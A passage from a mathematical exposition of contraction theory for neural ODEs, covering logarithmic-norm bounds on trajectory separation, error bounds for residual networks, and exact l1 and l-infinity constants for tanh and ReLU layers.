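Write $w(t) = x_1(t) - x_2(t)$ for the separation and $d(t) = \|w(t)\|$ for its length. In the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms $d$ can have corners, where it has no ordinary derivative. Take $dx/dt = Rx$, where $R$ has rows $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$, and two trajectories that start $(1, -1)$ apart. The gap in the second coordinate closes, passes through zero at about $t = 0.46$ and opens on the other side. Just before that moment the $\ell_1$ distance is falling at a rate of about 1.26, and just after it the rate is 0. The proof therefore uses the upper right derivative,

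$$D^+d(t) = \limsup_{h \to 0^+} \frac{d(t + h) - d(t)}{h},$$

which looks only forward in time and makes sense at corners too.

Over a short time $h$, the separation changes by $h$ times the difference in velocity, plus a remainder $r(h)$ that is small compared with $h$. The mean value argument behind the one-sided Lipschitz constant supplies a matrix $M$ with $f(x_1) - f(x_2) = Mw$ and $\mu(M) \le c$, whether or not $f$ has kinks. So

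$$w(t + h) = (I + hM)\,w(t) + r(h), \qquad d(t + h) \le \|I + hM\|\,d(t) + \|r(h)\|.$$

Subtract $d(t)$, divide by $h$ and let $h$ fall to 0. The definition of the logarithmic norm appears on the right:

$$D^+d(t) \le \mu(M)\,d(t) \le c\,d(t).$$

The left half of this is Coppel's inequality.

To extend the growth inequality from an instant to an interval, let $\psi(t) = e^{-ct}d(t)$. The inequality gives $D^+\psi(t) \le 0$ at every $t$, and a continuous function with that property cannot increase. Suppose $\psi(b) > \psi(a)$ for some $b > a$. Then some line through $(a, \psi(a))$ with positive slope $\eta$ passes below $(b, \psi(b))$. Let $s$ be the last time before $b$ at which the graph of $\psi$ meets this line. Between $s$ and $b$ the graph lies above the line, so $D^+\psi(s) \ge \eta > 0$, a contradiction. Hence $\psi(t) \le \psi(0)$ for $t \ge 0$, which gives the bound $d(t) \le e^{ct}d(0)$.

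Davydov and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if the bound holds with some rate for every pair of trajectories at all times, then the one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most that rate. So $c$ is the smallest exponential rate that holds for all pairs at all times, although a particular pair may have a much smaller one. If $c$ is known only on a region, the segment between the two states has to stay inside that region up to time $T$. *Beyond the Melnikov method* (2016) includes this condition in its version of the theorem.

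The bound also controls speed. For a vector field that does not change with time, $x(t)$ and $x(t + s)$ are two trajectories of the same equation. Applying the bound to them, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ fall to 0 gives

$$\|f(x(t))\| \le e^{ct}\,\|f(x(0))\|.$$

In a contracting system, then, every trajectory slows down.

### Rates that change over time

Nothing in the proof requires the rate to be constant. If $c(t)$ is a continuous function that bounds $\mu(J)$ on the segment between the two states at time $t$, the same argument with $\psi(t) = e^{-\int_0^t c(s)\,ds}\,d(t)$ gives

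$$d(T) \le \exp\Big(\int_0^T c(t)\,dt\Big)\,d(0).$$

A period of possible growth does no harm if enough decay comes before or after it.

The layer $dx/dt = \tanh(Rx)$ shows the gain. One trajectory rests at the origin. Another starts at $(1, 1)$ and stays on the diagonal, at $(s, s)$ with $ds/dt = -\tanh(s)$, reaching $s \approx 0.42$ at $T = 1$. The largest $\ell_\infty$ logarithmic norm on the segment between the two states is minus the tanh slope at $s$. That slope is 0.42 at the start and rises as $s$ shrinks. Using the starting slope throughout bounds the separation at $T = 1$ by a factor of $e^{-0.42} \approx 0.66$ times its initial value. Integrating the slope along the motion gives $e^{-0.65} \approx 0.52$, and the true factor is 0.42. A constant valid for all states would be 0, because tanh slopes come arbitrarily close to 0, and would give a factor of 1.

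In practice, one often works over short time windows. *Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014) bounds the flow over a time step $h$ using the largest logarithmic norm on a convex set that contains the trajectories during that step. Multiplying the factors from successive steps gives a discrete form of the integral. *Sensitivity of ODE Solutions and Quantities of Interest* (2024) instead uses the rate along one computed trajectory. The exact local rate is difficult to compute, so the paper uses a Taylor expansion. Dropping the higher-order terms of such an expansion gives only an estimate, and a guarantee requires a bound on the dropped terms.

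### How fast trajectories can approach

A lower bound on the distance comes almost for free. The field $-f$ runs the same motion backwards, from the states at time $T$ to the states at time 0. If $c^-$ is the largest value of $\mu(-J)$, the upper bound for $-f$ reads $d(0) \le e^{c^-T}d(T)$, or

$$d(T) \ge e^{-c^-T}\,d(0).$$

In *Polynomial normal forms for ODEs near a center-saddle equilibrium point*, Delshams and Zgliczyński (2024) state the upper and lower bounds together and apply the same two rates to the derivative of the flow with respect to its starting state. In $\ell_2$, both rates come from the symmetric part of $J$. Its largest eigenvalue bounds the growth from above, and its smallest eigenvalue bounds the growth from below.

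For $dx/dt = Rx$, the values of $\mu(-R)$ are 4 in $\ell_1$, about 4.08 in $\ell_2$ and 5 in $\ell_\infty$. At $T = 1$, every separation therefore keeps at least $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ of its initial $\ell_1$ length. Separations along $(1, -2)$ shrink to exactly this fraction, because $(1, -2)$ is an eigenvector of $R$ with eigenvalue $-4$. This lower bound matters for a classifier, which has to keep its classes apart.

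### Errors in the vector field

Now let $x$ follow $f$ while $y$ follows a field that differs from $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\delta$ be their distance at the start. Their difference in velocity splits into $f(y) - f(x)$, which the growth inequality already covers, and the error, which can lengthen the separation at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$D^+d(t) \le c\,d(t) + \varepsilon.$$

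For $\psi(t) = e^{-ct}d(t)$ this means $D^+\psi(t) \le \varepsilon e^{-ct}$. Integrating from 0 to $T$ and multiplying by $e^{cT}$ gives, for $c \ne 0$,

$$d(T) \le e^{cT}\delta + \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{cT} - 1}{c}.$$

The fraction is the integral of $e^{c(T - s)}$ over all times $s$ up to $T$: an error that enters at time $s$ has $T - s$ left in which to grow or decay. When $c = 0$ errors do neither. They simply add up, and the bound is

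$$d(T) \le \delta + \varepsilon T.$$

For $c = -1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is $0.1\,(1 - e^{-T})$, which is 0.063 at $T = 1$ and 0.099 at $T = 5$ and never exceeds 0.1. With an ordinary Lipschitz constant of 1 in place of $c$, the bound is $0.1\,(e^T - 1)$, which is 14.7 at $T = 5$.

For any negative $c$, the error term stays below $\varepsilon/|c|$ however long the system runs. In *Modeling collective behaviors*, Zhang, Ringh and colleagues (2018) use this bound for simplified models of crowds, which track a few averages instead of every individual. They point out that choosing the simplified model means trading accuracy against stability, since the choice fixes both $\varepsilon$ and $c$. A model with half the $\varepsilon$ of the one above but with $c = +1$ has the error term $0.05\,(e^T - 1)$, which passes 0.1 at about $T = 1.1$ and keeps growing.

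Only one of the two fields needs a known constant. If the network approximates a physical system whose equations are hard to analyse, one can take $c$ from the network. The error bound $\varepsilon$ must then hold along the true trajectory, because the split now evaluates the network at both states but the physical system only at the true state.

The error may also change abruptly, since *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (2007) proves the bound for any bounded, measurable disturbance. Davydov and colleagues treat a field that depends on an outside signal. Their $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the signal times the field's sensitivity to the signal. In the layer $\sigma(Ax + b)$, the signal can be the bias $b$. Since the slopes of $\sigma$ are at most 1, an error $\Delta b$ in the bias changes the velocity by at most $\|\Delta b\|$ in each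 of the three norms.

The second curve $y(t)$ need not solve a differential equation. *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (Wilczak and Zgliczyński, 2018) uses a version of the bound in which $y(t)$ is any piecewise smooth curve and $\varepsilon$ bounds its residual $\|dy/dt - f(y)\|$, the mismatch between its velocity and the field. So one can run an ordinary solver, join its output points with a curve, and then measure the residual. The paper uses the bound in a rigorous, computer-assisted proof that an equation for flame fronts behaves chaotically.

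### The three norms on one matrix

For $dx/dt = Rx$ and $T = 1$, all the factors are easy to compute. The last column gives the norm of the matrix exponential $e^R$, which is the largest factor by which the flow actually stretches a separation.

| Norm | Grönwall, $e^{\lVert R \rVert}$ | Logarithmic norm, $e^{\mu(R)}$ | True largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | about 55 | 1 | 0.484 |
| $\ell_2$ | about 62 | 0.399 | 0.386 |
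| $\ell_\infty$ | about 148 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The $\ell_\infty$ bound is exact because $R$ maps $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$. Two trajectories that start $(1, 1)$ apart are $e^{-t}(1, 1)$ apart at time $t$, so their distance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ by $T = 1$ in every norm. In $\ell_1$ the bound is about twice the true value. The logarithmic norm $\mu_1(R) = 0$ is the initial growth rate of a separation along the first coordinate. The flow then turns that separation towards $(1, 1)$, where it shrinks, but the constant-rate bound applies the worst instantaneous rate for the whole second.

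### Converting between norms

The cost of converting a certificate to another norm depends on the direction. For a vector with $n$ coordinates,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \|x\|_1, \qquad \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|x\|_\infty, \qquad \|x\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|x\|_2.$$

Moving from a larger norm to a smaller one is free, and moving the other way costs up to $\sqrt{n}$, or $n$ from $\ell_\infty$ all the way to $\ell_1$. Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\delta$, and the certificate is Euclidean with constant $c_2$. Then

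$$\|w(T)\|_\infty \le \|w(T)\|_2 \le e^{c_2T}\,\|w(0)\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,e^{c_2T}\,\delta.$$

When the state is an MNIST image, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28. To match a direct $\ell_\infty$ certificate, $c_2$ would have to be lower than the $\ell_\infty$ constant by $\ln(28)/T$, which is about 3.3 for $T = 1$. Converting between norms multiplies the bound by a fixed factor, while the effect of a lower constant grows exponentially with time. So the norm with the lowest constant gives the tightest bound over a long time, but over a short time in high dimension, the tightest bound usually comes from the norm in which the threat is measured.

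With only two coordinates, converting between norms adds only a small factor, and the converted bound can be tighter than the direct one. For disturbances measured in $\ell_1$, the direct bound for $R$ at $T = 1$ is 1. Converting the Euclidean bound gives $\sqrt{2} \times 0.399 \approx 0.56$, much closer to the true 0.484. It makes sense to compute all three constants, convert the bound from each to the norm of interest and keep the smallest result.

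It also matters how a change to the input is spread across the pixels. A change of size $\delta$ to a single pixel has length $\delta$ in all three norms, so if the output margin is in $\ell_\infty$, any of the certificates applies without an extra factor. A small change to every pixel at once can require a large factor. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, warn that a network with a small Euclidean Lipschitz constant can still be very sensitive to such changes. For example, the function that adds up 784 pixels and divides by 28 has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, but raising every pixel by $\delta$ raises its value by $28\delta$.

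Their experiments used this conversion to compare two kinds of implicit network, whose output is the solution of an equation $x = F(x)$ that depends on the input. They trained networks with an $\ell_\infty$ condition and compared them, on the colour images of CIFAR-10, with a network built on a Euclidean condition. They had only an $\ell_2$ bound for the Euclidean network, and converting it multiplied it by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, because each image has 3,072 coordinates, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ networks had higher certified robustness, though part of the difference came from the conversion. They also kept more of their accuracy under a gradient-based attack, a test that did not involve the conversion.

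### Euler steps and residual networks

A residual network takes finite steps, $x_{k+1} = x_k + hf(x_k)$. The separation of two inputs after one step is $(I + hM)w$, with $M$ as before, so what counts is $\|I + hM\|$ at the actual step length and not in the limit. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ nothing changes as long as the steps are short enough:

$$\|I + hA\| = 1 + h\mu(A) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le h \le \frac{1}{\max_i |a_{ii}|}.$$

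Up to that length no diagonal entry $1 + ha_{ii}$ is negative, so the calculation behind the formula for $\mu$ is exact before taking any limit. In the layer $\sigma(Ax + b)$ each diagonal entry of the Jacobian is a slope between 0 and 1 times $a_{ii}$, so one threshold works for all states. After $N = T/h$ steps,

$$\|w_N\| \le (1 + hc)^N\,\|w_0\| \le e^{cT}\,\|w_0\|,$$

because $1 + hc \le e^{hc}$. The separation bound for the neural ODE therefore holds for the residual network as it stands. It needs no estimate of the gap between the two models, since it compares two inputs to the same network.

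For $R$ the threshold is $h = 1/3$, and

$$I + \tfrac13 R = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows sum to $2/3$, which equals $1 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-1)$. Three steps reach $T = 1$ with a factor of $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.296$, below the flow's factor of 0.368. For longer steps, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $I + hR$ rises, reaching 1 at $h = 0.4$ and 4 at $h = 1$, the step length of an ordinary residual block. Such a block sends the separation $(1, -1)$ to $(-2, 4)$, so the network can quadruple a disturbance in one layer even though the flow with the same weights contracts.

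In the Euclidean norm a second-order term remains at every step length. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

$$\|w_{k+1}\|_2^2 \le (1 + 2hc + h^2L^2)\,\|w_k\|_2^2,$$

with $L = \|A\|_2$ when $f(x) = Ax$. For $R$ the bracket is below 1 only if $h$ is less than about 0.108. At $h = 1/3$ it gives a factor of 1.51 per step, although the true norm of $I + \tfrac13R$ is 0.763. Even the true norm exceeds $1 + h\mu_2(R) \approx 0.694$, so the simple $\ell_\infty$ rule would be false here. With ten steps the expansion certifies a factor of 0.94 at $T = 1$, and with a hundred steps 0.43, on the way to the 0.399 of the flow.

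Jafarpour and colleagues use the same difference to compute the output of their implicit networks. Their iteration, $x_{k+1} = (1 - \alpha)x_k + \alpha F(x_k)$, is an Euler step of length $\alpha$ for $dx/dt = -x + F(x)$. For an arbitrary norm, their theorem guarantees a contraction factor of roughly $1 - 1/(4\kappa^2)$ per step at best, where $\kappa$ is a condition number that compares the ordinary Lipschitz constant with the one-sided one. For $\ell_\infty$, the factor is $1 - 1/\kappa_\infty$, where the condition number $\kappa_\infty$ is no larger than $\kappa$. If both condition numbers are 10, the factors are 0.9975 and 0.9, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about forty times as many steps with the general bound.

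### The gap between network and flow

Sometimes the question does concern two models, as when someone has verified the neural ODE but deploys the residual network. The bound for an erroneous vector field answers it. Join the Euler points with straight lines. During step $k$ the curve moves with velocity $f(x_k)$, while the field at its current position differs from that by at most $Lh\|f(x_k)\|$. If $V$ is the largest speed $\|f(x_k)\|$ over all steps, the residual is at most $LhV$, and for $c \ne 0$ the distance between the two outputs is at most

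$$LhV\,\frac{e^{cT} - 1}{c}.$$

The classical error bound for Euler's method has $L$ in place of $c$ in the fraction and grows exponentially with $T$. When $c$ is negative, the gap stays below $LhV/|c|$ at any depth. In $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, with steps below the threshold, the speed never increases when $c \le 0$, so $V$ is the speed at the input.

The formula gives a valid but loose bound. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the flow of $R$ ends at 0.368 in each coordinate and three Euler steps end at 0.296, a gap of 0.07. With $L = 5$ and $V = 1$, the $\ell_\infty$ bound is 1.05. Measuring the residual along the actual curve, where it never exceeds $1/3$, reduces the bound to 0.21.

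Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, prove a bound on the error between a neural ODE and a residual network. Their residual network has a single block, $y = u + f(u)$, which is one Euler step of length 1. If every output of one model lies inside the safe set by more than the error bound, the other model's outputs are safe too, so an engineer can verify whichever model is easier to analyse. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* specialises its Euler-based error bound to standard residual blocks, which have two weight matrices.

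These results compare a neural ODE with the network that Euler's method produces from it. If each layer has its own weights, the layers must also vary smoothly with depth. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* proves that gradient descent preserves this smoothness when the residual functions are linear and the initial loss is small enough.

Training can also undermine the comparison. *ResNet After All* reports that if a neural ODE is trained with a solver whose steps are too coarse, testing it with another solver of equal or smaller numerical error sharply reduces the model's accuracy. The trained weights then work only with the steps used in training. For such a model, the bound should come from $\|I + hJ\|$ at the step length in use, rather than from the flow.

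## Exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants for one tanh or ReLU layer

To bound the one-sided Lipschitz constant of the layer $\sigma(Ax + b)$, one has to bound the logarithmic norm of its Jacobian $DA$ at every state. If the slopes in $D$ lie in an interval $[m, 1]$ with $m \ge 0$, one can use the worst-case constant

$$\max_D \mu(DA),$$

the largest logarithmic norm over all slope matrices with entries between $m$ and 1. Because $\mu$ is convex, the maximum lies at a corner of the box of possible slopes $d_1, \dots, d_n$, where every slope is either $m$ or 1. That leaves $2^n$ corners, about $10^{236}$ of them for a layer with one neuron per MNIST pixel.

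A layer with two neurons has only four. For the example matrix $R$ and slopes in $[0, 1]$, they are:

| Slopes $(d_1, d_2)$ | Rows of $DR$ | $\mu_\infty(DR)$ | $\mu_1(DR)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(-2, 1)$ and $(2, -3)$ | −1 | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(-2, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ and $(2, -3)$ | 0 | 2 |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case constant is 0 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2 in $\ell_1$. A corner with equal slopes reaches the maximum in $\ell_\infty$, but only the mixed corner with the first neuron off and the second on reaches it in $\ell_1$. Both facts generalise to layers of any size, which makes the two constants easy to compute.

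### The two-corner lemma

Davydov and colleagues proved that in $\ell_\infty$ two corners always suffice, the one with every slope at $m$ and the one with every slope at 1. Their lemma also allows a leak term $-Cx$ in the velocity, where $C$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $c_i \ge 0$, so that each coordinate decays by itself at rate $c_i$. The Jacobian is then $-C + DA$, and the lemma states that

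$$\max_D \mu_\infty(-C + DA) = \max\big\{\mu_\infty(-C + mA),\ \mu_\infty(-C + A)\big\}.$$

The proof looks at one row at a time. Row $i$ of $-C + DA$ has the diagonal entry $-c_i + d_ia_{ii}$ and the off-diagonal entries $d_ia_{ij}$. The slope $d_i$ is not negative, so it comes out of the absolute values, and the row contributes

$$-c_i + d_ir_i, \qquad r_i = a_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}|a_{ij}|,$$

to the formula for $\mu_\infty$. No other slope appears in this expression, so each row has its own separate maximum. If $r_i$ is positive, the row is largest at $d_i = 1$, and if $r_i$ is negative, at $d_i = m$.

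Different rows may reach their largest values at different ends of the interval, but $\mu_\infty$ is the maximum over rows. Suppose the largest value over all rows and slopes occurs in a row with slope 1. Setting every slope to 1 keeps that value, and no other row can exceed it. The same argument applies if that row has slope $m$. The maximum is therefore always attained at one of the two uniform corners.

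Fang and Kincaid proved a looser inequality of this kind in 1996. Jafarpour and colleagues found the exact value for slopes between 0 and 1, and Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2022), in *Non-Euclidean Contractivity of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended it to any interval of nonnegative slopes. The lemma in the later paper by the same three researchers also covers negative slopes. Row $i$ then contributes $-c_i + d_ia_{ii} + |d_i|\sum_{j \ne i}|a_{ij}|$, which is still convex in $d_i$, so its maximum is still at an end of the interval.

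Negative slopes can increase the constant. The activation SiLU, which multiplies its input $u$ by $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, has slopes from about $-0.1$ to $1.1$. For a SiLU layer with weight matrix $R$ and no leak, the two corners give $0.1\,\mu_\infty(-R) = 0.5$ and $1.1\,\mu_\infty(R) = -1.1$, so the constant is 0.5 instead of 0. If we know only that the slopes lie in $[-1, 1]$, the constant is the larger of $\mu_\infty(A)$ and $\mu_\infty(-A)$, which equals the ordinary norm $\|A\|_\infty$. This norm is 5 for $R$, so the advantage over Grönwall's bound disappears. Similarly, the Euclidean conditions in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) admit more weight matrices when the activation never decreases, as is the case for tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid.

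The lemma depends on the norm. In $\ell_2$, switching off only the second neuron of $R$ gives a larger value than either uniform corner.

### Slopes on the left or on the right

In the Hopfield model the activation acts before the weights:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -Cx + A\sigma(x) + b.$$

The Hopfield model's Jacobian is $-C + AD$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ of activation slopes multiplies $A$ on the right. The firing-rate model, $dx/dt = -Cx + \sigma(Ax + b)$, applies the activation after the affine map. With ReLU, a state of the firing-rate model that starts nonnegative stays nonnegative, so its coordinates can represent the firing rates of neurons. Hopfield states can become negative, and neuroscientists interpret them as membrane potentials.

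If all leaks equal the same number $\gamma$, a substitution turns one model into the other. Let $x$ follow the firing-rate model and put $y = Ax + b$. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = A\big(-\gamma x + \sigma(y)\big) = -\gamma y + A\sigma(y) + \gamma b,$$

which is a Hopfield model with the same weights. But the substitution also changes distances, because two states that differ by $w$ become states that differ by $Aw$. The two models therefore have different constants in the same norm.

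With the slopes on either side of $A$ and two norms, there are four cases. Write $A_m$ for the matrix $A$ with its diagonal entries multiplied by $m$ and all other entries unchanged. For slopes in $[m, 1]$ with $m \ge 0$, the worst-case constant is the larger of the two values in each cell:

| Jacobian | In $\ell_\infty$ | In $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-C + DA$ (firing-rate) | $\mu_\infty(-C + mA)$, $\mu_\infty(-C + A)$ | $\mu_1(-C + A_m)$, $\mu_1(-C + A)$ |
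| $-C + AD$ (Hopfield) | $\mu_\infty(-C + A_m)$, $\mu_\infty(-C + A)$ | $\mu_1(-C + mA)$, $\mu_1(-C + A)$ |

The upper left cell is the two-corner lemma. For the upper right cell, consider column $j$ of $-C + DA$, which contributes

$$-c_j + d_ja_{jj} + \sum_{i \ne j} d_i|a_{ij}|$$

to the formula for $\mu_1$. This expression contains all $n$ slopes. It is largest when every slope other than $d_j$ equals 1, and when $d_j$ equals 1 for a positive $a_{jj}$ and $m$ for a negative one. The value is then the larger of $a_{jj}$ and $ma_{jj}$, plus the absolute values of the other entries in the column, minus the leak. Taking the largest column gives the formula. The matrix $A_m$ need not equal $DA$ for any $D$. It is only a device for computing the value, and the layer reaches that value at a corner with at most one slope at $m$.

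Transposing a matrix exchanges its rows and columns, so $\mu_1(-C + AD) = \mu_\infty(-C + DA^\top)$, and the lower row of the table follows from the upper one. The $\ell_1$ constant of the Hopfield model with weights $A$ equals the $\ell_\infty$ constant of the firing-rate model with weights $A^\top$. In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) found the same symmetry in their Euclidean conditions. A matrix satisfies the conditions for one model exactly when its transpose satisfies them for the other.

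Davydov and colleagues (2022) describe the Hopfield model as naturally suited to $\ell_1$ and the firing-rate model to $\ell_\infty$. The difference comes from which weights share a slope. In the firing-rate model, all the weights into neuron $i$ are multiplied by that neuron's slope, so when it saturates, its inputs and its self-inhibition shrink in proportion. The $\ell_1$ norm instead compares a neuron's self-weight with its weights into other neurons, which are multiplied by the slopes of those other neurons. The neuron's self-inhibition can therefore vanish while its effect on its neighbours continues at full strength.

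The ReLU layer $dx/dt = \mathrm{ReLU}(Rx)$ does this at the state $(1, 0)$, where $Rx = (-2, 2)$, so the first neuron is off and the second is on. Let one trajectory start at $(1, 0)$ and another at $(1 + \varepsilon, 0)$, with $\varepsilon > 0$ small. The first coordinates do not move, so they stay $\varepsilon$ apart. The gap between the second coordinates initially grows at rate $2\varepsilon$ and levels off at $\tfrac23\varepsilon$. The $\ell_1$ distance therefore starts growing at relative rate 2, the worst-case constant in that norm, while the $\ell_\infty$ distance stays at $\varepsilon$.

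For the Hopfield layer $R\sigma(x)$, the two values are swapped, giving 0 in $\ell_1$ and 2 in $\ell_\infty$. If every connection had its own activation function, no two weights would share a slope, and the less favourable formula with $A_m$ would apply in both norms.

### Layers without a leak

Without a leak, the $\ell_\infty$ constant of $\sigma(Ax + b)$ is the larger of $m\mu_\infty(A)$ and $\mu_\infty(A)$. For tanh and ReLU, $m = 0$, and the constant becomes

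$$\max\big(0,\ \mu_\infty(A)\big).$$

It is never negative, however strongly the neurons inhibit themselves. For $R$, the bound therefore guarantees only that $\ell_\infty$ distances do not grow, which is still much tighter than Grönwall's bound.

No other norm could certify global contraction here, because when all slopes are 0, the Jacobian is the zero matrix, whose logarithmic norm is 0 in every norm. A ReLU layer with an invertible $A$ has a region of states where every neuron is off. The velocity there is zero, so the distance between any two states in that region stays constant. In a tanh layer the slopes never reach 0, but they come arbitrarily close to it far from the origin, so no positive contraction rate holds everywhere.

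An even simpler obstacle arises when $A$ is not invertible. Some nonzero vector $v$ then satisfies $Av = 0$, so $f(x + v) = f(x)$ for every state $x$. Shifting a trajectory by $v$ gives another trajectory, and the two always differ by $v$, whatever the activation function.

Raising the lowest slope $m$ above 0 removes the first obstacle. If $\mu_\infty(A)$ is negative, the constant is then $m\mu_\infty(A)$, and the layer contracts. For $R$ the constant is $-m$. The leaky ReLU mentioned earlier has slope 0.1 for negative inputs, so its constant is $-0.1$, and $\ell_\infty$ distances shrink to at most $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ of their initial values by $T = 1$. This explains why De Marinis and colleagues modify ReLU before requiring contraction. The certified rate is small because the bound allows every neuron to stay at its lowest slope all the time.

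In $\ell_1$ the same modification helps much less. The two columns of $R$ give $2 - 2m$ and $1 - 3m$ when each column's own neuron has its lowest slope, so the constant is $2 - 2m$. For the leaky ReLU this is 1.8, and the $\ell_1$ bound at $T = 1$ is a factor of about 6. The constant is not negative for any $m$ up to 1, so it would not certify contraction there.

For the Hopfield form without a leak, $dx/dt = A\sigma(x)$, the matching result is in $\ell_1$. Davydov and colleagues call this a Persidskii-type model, and their theorem on it also requires a positive lowest slope. In the plain $\ell_1$ norm, the model contracts at rate $m|\mu_1(A)|$ if $\mu_1(A)$ is negative. (Rescaling the coordinates can relax the condition on $A$, but not the one on $m$.)

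### What a leak term changes

A leak keeps working when the neurons saturate. For the firing-rate model with slopes in $[0, 1]$, the two corners give

$$\max\Big\{-\min_i c_i,\ \mu_\infty(-C + A)\Big\}$$

as the $\ell_\infty$ constant. It is negative exactly when every leak $c_i$ is positive and exceeds the row value $r_i$. The Hopfield model obeys the same rule in $\ell_1$, with column values instead of row values.

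If all leaks equal 1, the constant is $-1 + \max(0, \mu_\infty(A))$, so the model contracts whenever $\mu_\infty(A) < 1$. Jafarpour and colleagues interpret this condition as requiring the total strength of each neuron's connections to other neurons to stay below 1 plus its self-attenuation $-a_{ii}$. A neuron that strongly inhibits itself can therefore have strong connections. The usual condition $\|A\|_\infty < 1$ does not allow this, and $R$, whose norm is 5, violates it even though $\mu_\infty(R) < 1$. The difference also matters for implicit networks, because their output is an equilibrium of the leaky model and contraction guarantees that exactly one exists.

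With a unit leak, the tanh or ReLU layer built from $R$ has $\ell_\infty$ constant $-1$, so by $T = 1$ distances in that norm have shrunk to at most $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ times their initial values. The $\ell_1$ constant is $-1 + 2 = 1$, which allows $\ell_1$ distances to grow by a factor of up to $e \approx 2.72$ over the same time. Proving contraction with the $\ell_1$ constant would require a common leak greater than 2.

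The leak also limits the certifiable contraction rate. The matrix $-I + R$ has $\mu_\infty = -2$, so the layer contracts at rate 2 where all slopes are 1. But where the slopes are close to 0, only the leak remains, so the global rate is 1. When slopes range down to 0, stronger self-inhibition in $A$ can prevent growth but cannot raise the global contraction rate above the smallest leak.

If every row value is negative, large slopes do not worsen the bound, because the slope multiplies a negative number. Davydov and colleagues use this to treat activations with unbounded slopes, such as the squared ReLU, $\max(0, u)^2$. With this activation, the firing-rate model with a unit leak and weight matrix $R$ also contracts at rate 1, even though its vector field has no finite Lipschitz constant.

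All this requires the leak to be linear. In the model $dx/dt = Ax - C\sigma(x)$, also in their paper, the connections are linear and the decay passes through the activation. The worst case occurs when every slope equals $m$, which gives the constant $\mu_\infty(A - mC)$. For tanh and ReLU, where $m = 0$, this is $\mu_\infty(A)$, as if there were no decay term.

A model of opinions on a social network lies exactly on the boundary. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, use it as a test case:

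$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -Cx + \nu\tanh(Ax), \qquad c_i = \sum_j a_{ij}.$$

Here the weights $a_{ij} \ge 0$ measure how much person $i$ listens to person $j$, and $\nu$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the influence. Row $i$ contributes at most $-c_i + \nu c_i$, so the constant is $-(1 - \nu)\min_i c_i$. At $\nu = 1$ the constant is 0, and opinions can still converge, but not necessarily exponentially. If every $c_i$ equals $\gamma$ and everyone holds the same opinion $s$, then $ds/dt = -\gamma s + \tanh(\gamma s)$. For small $s$ this is close to $-\gamma^3s^3/3$, so $s$ decays only like $1/\sqrt t$.

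Kuang and Lin also proved that leaks are unavoidable in these norms. A Lipschitz vector field has a constant of at most 0 in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ if and only if one can write it as

$$f(x) = -\gamma x + \phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\gamma$ in the same norm. One direction follows from $\mu(-\gamma I + J) \le -\gamma + \|J\|$. For the other, choose $\gamma$ large enough that adding $\gamma I$ makes every diagonal entry of the Jacobian nonnegative. The logarithmic norm and the ordinary norm then agree, so the Lipschitz constant of $\phi(x) = f(x) + \gamma x$ is $\gamma$ plus the constant of $f$, which is at most $\gamma$.

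The layer $\tanh(Rx)$ has no explicit leak term, but the most negative diagonal entry of $R$ is $-3$, so $\gamma = 3$ works. The remainder $\phi(x) = 3x + \tanh(Rx)$ has a Jacobian with row sums $3 - d_1$ and $3 - d_2$, so its $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant is 3. This equals $\gamma$, so the bound gives no contraction. Adding $-x$ to the velocity raises $\gamma$ to 4 without changing $\phi$, which gives a contraction rate of $4 - 3 = 1$.

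### Removing neurons and connections

The formulas take the absolute values of all connections between different neurons, so deleting such a connection cannot raise the constant. Neither can deleting a neuron, which removes a row and a column. A firing-rate network with an $\ell_\infty$ certificate, or a Hopfield network with an $\ell_1$ certificate, therefore keeps its certificate after this kind of pruning.

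Criteria that let connections cancel do not offer this protection. Davydov and colleagues give the example

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 15 \\ -1 & -15 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Opposite entries cancel in the symmetric part, so $\mu_2(A) = 0$. By a classical criterion, the Hopfield model with these weights, a unit leak and slopes in $[0, 1]$ has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory. Deleting the weight $-15$ from neuron 2 to neuron 3 gives the Jacobian an eigenvalue of about 1.2 where all slopes equal 1, so small disturbances can grow. The original network fails the $\ell_1$ test because $\mu_1(A) = 16$. The test ignores cancellation, which makes it stricter than necessary for this network, but its certificates do not depend on a precise balance between two strong connections.

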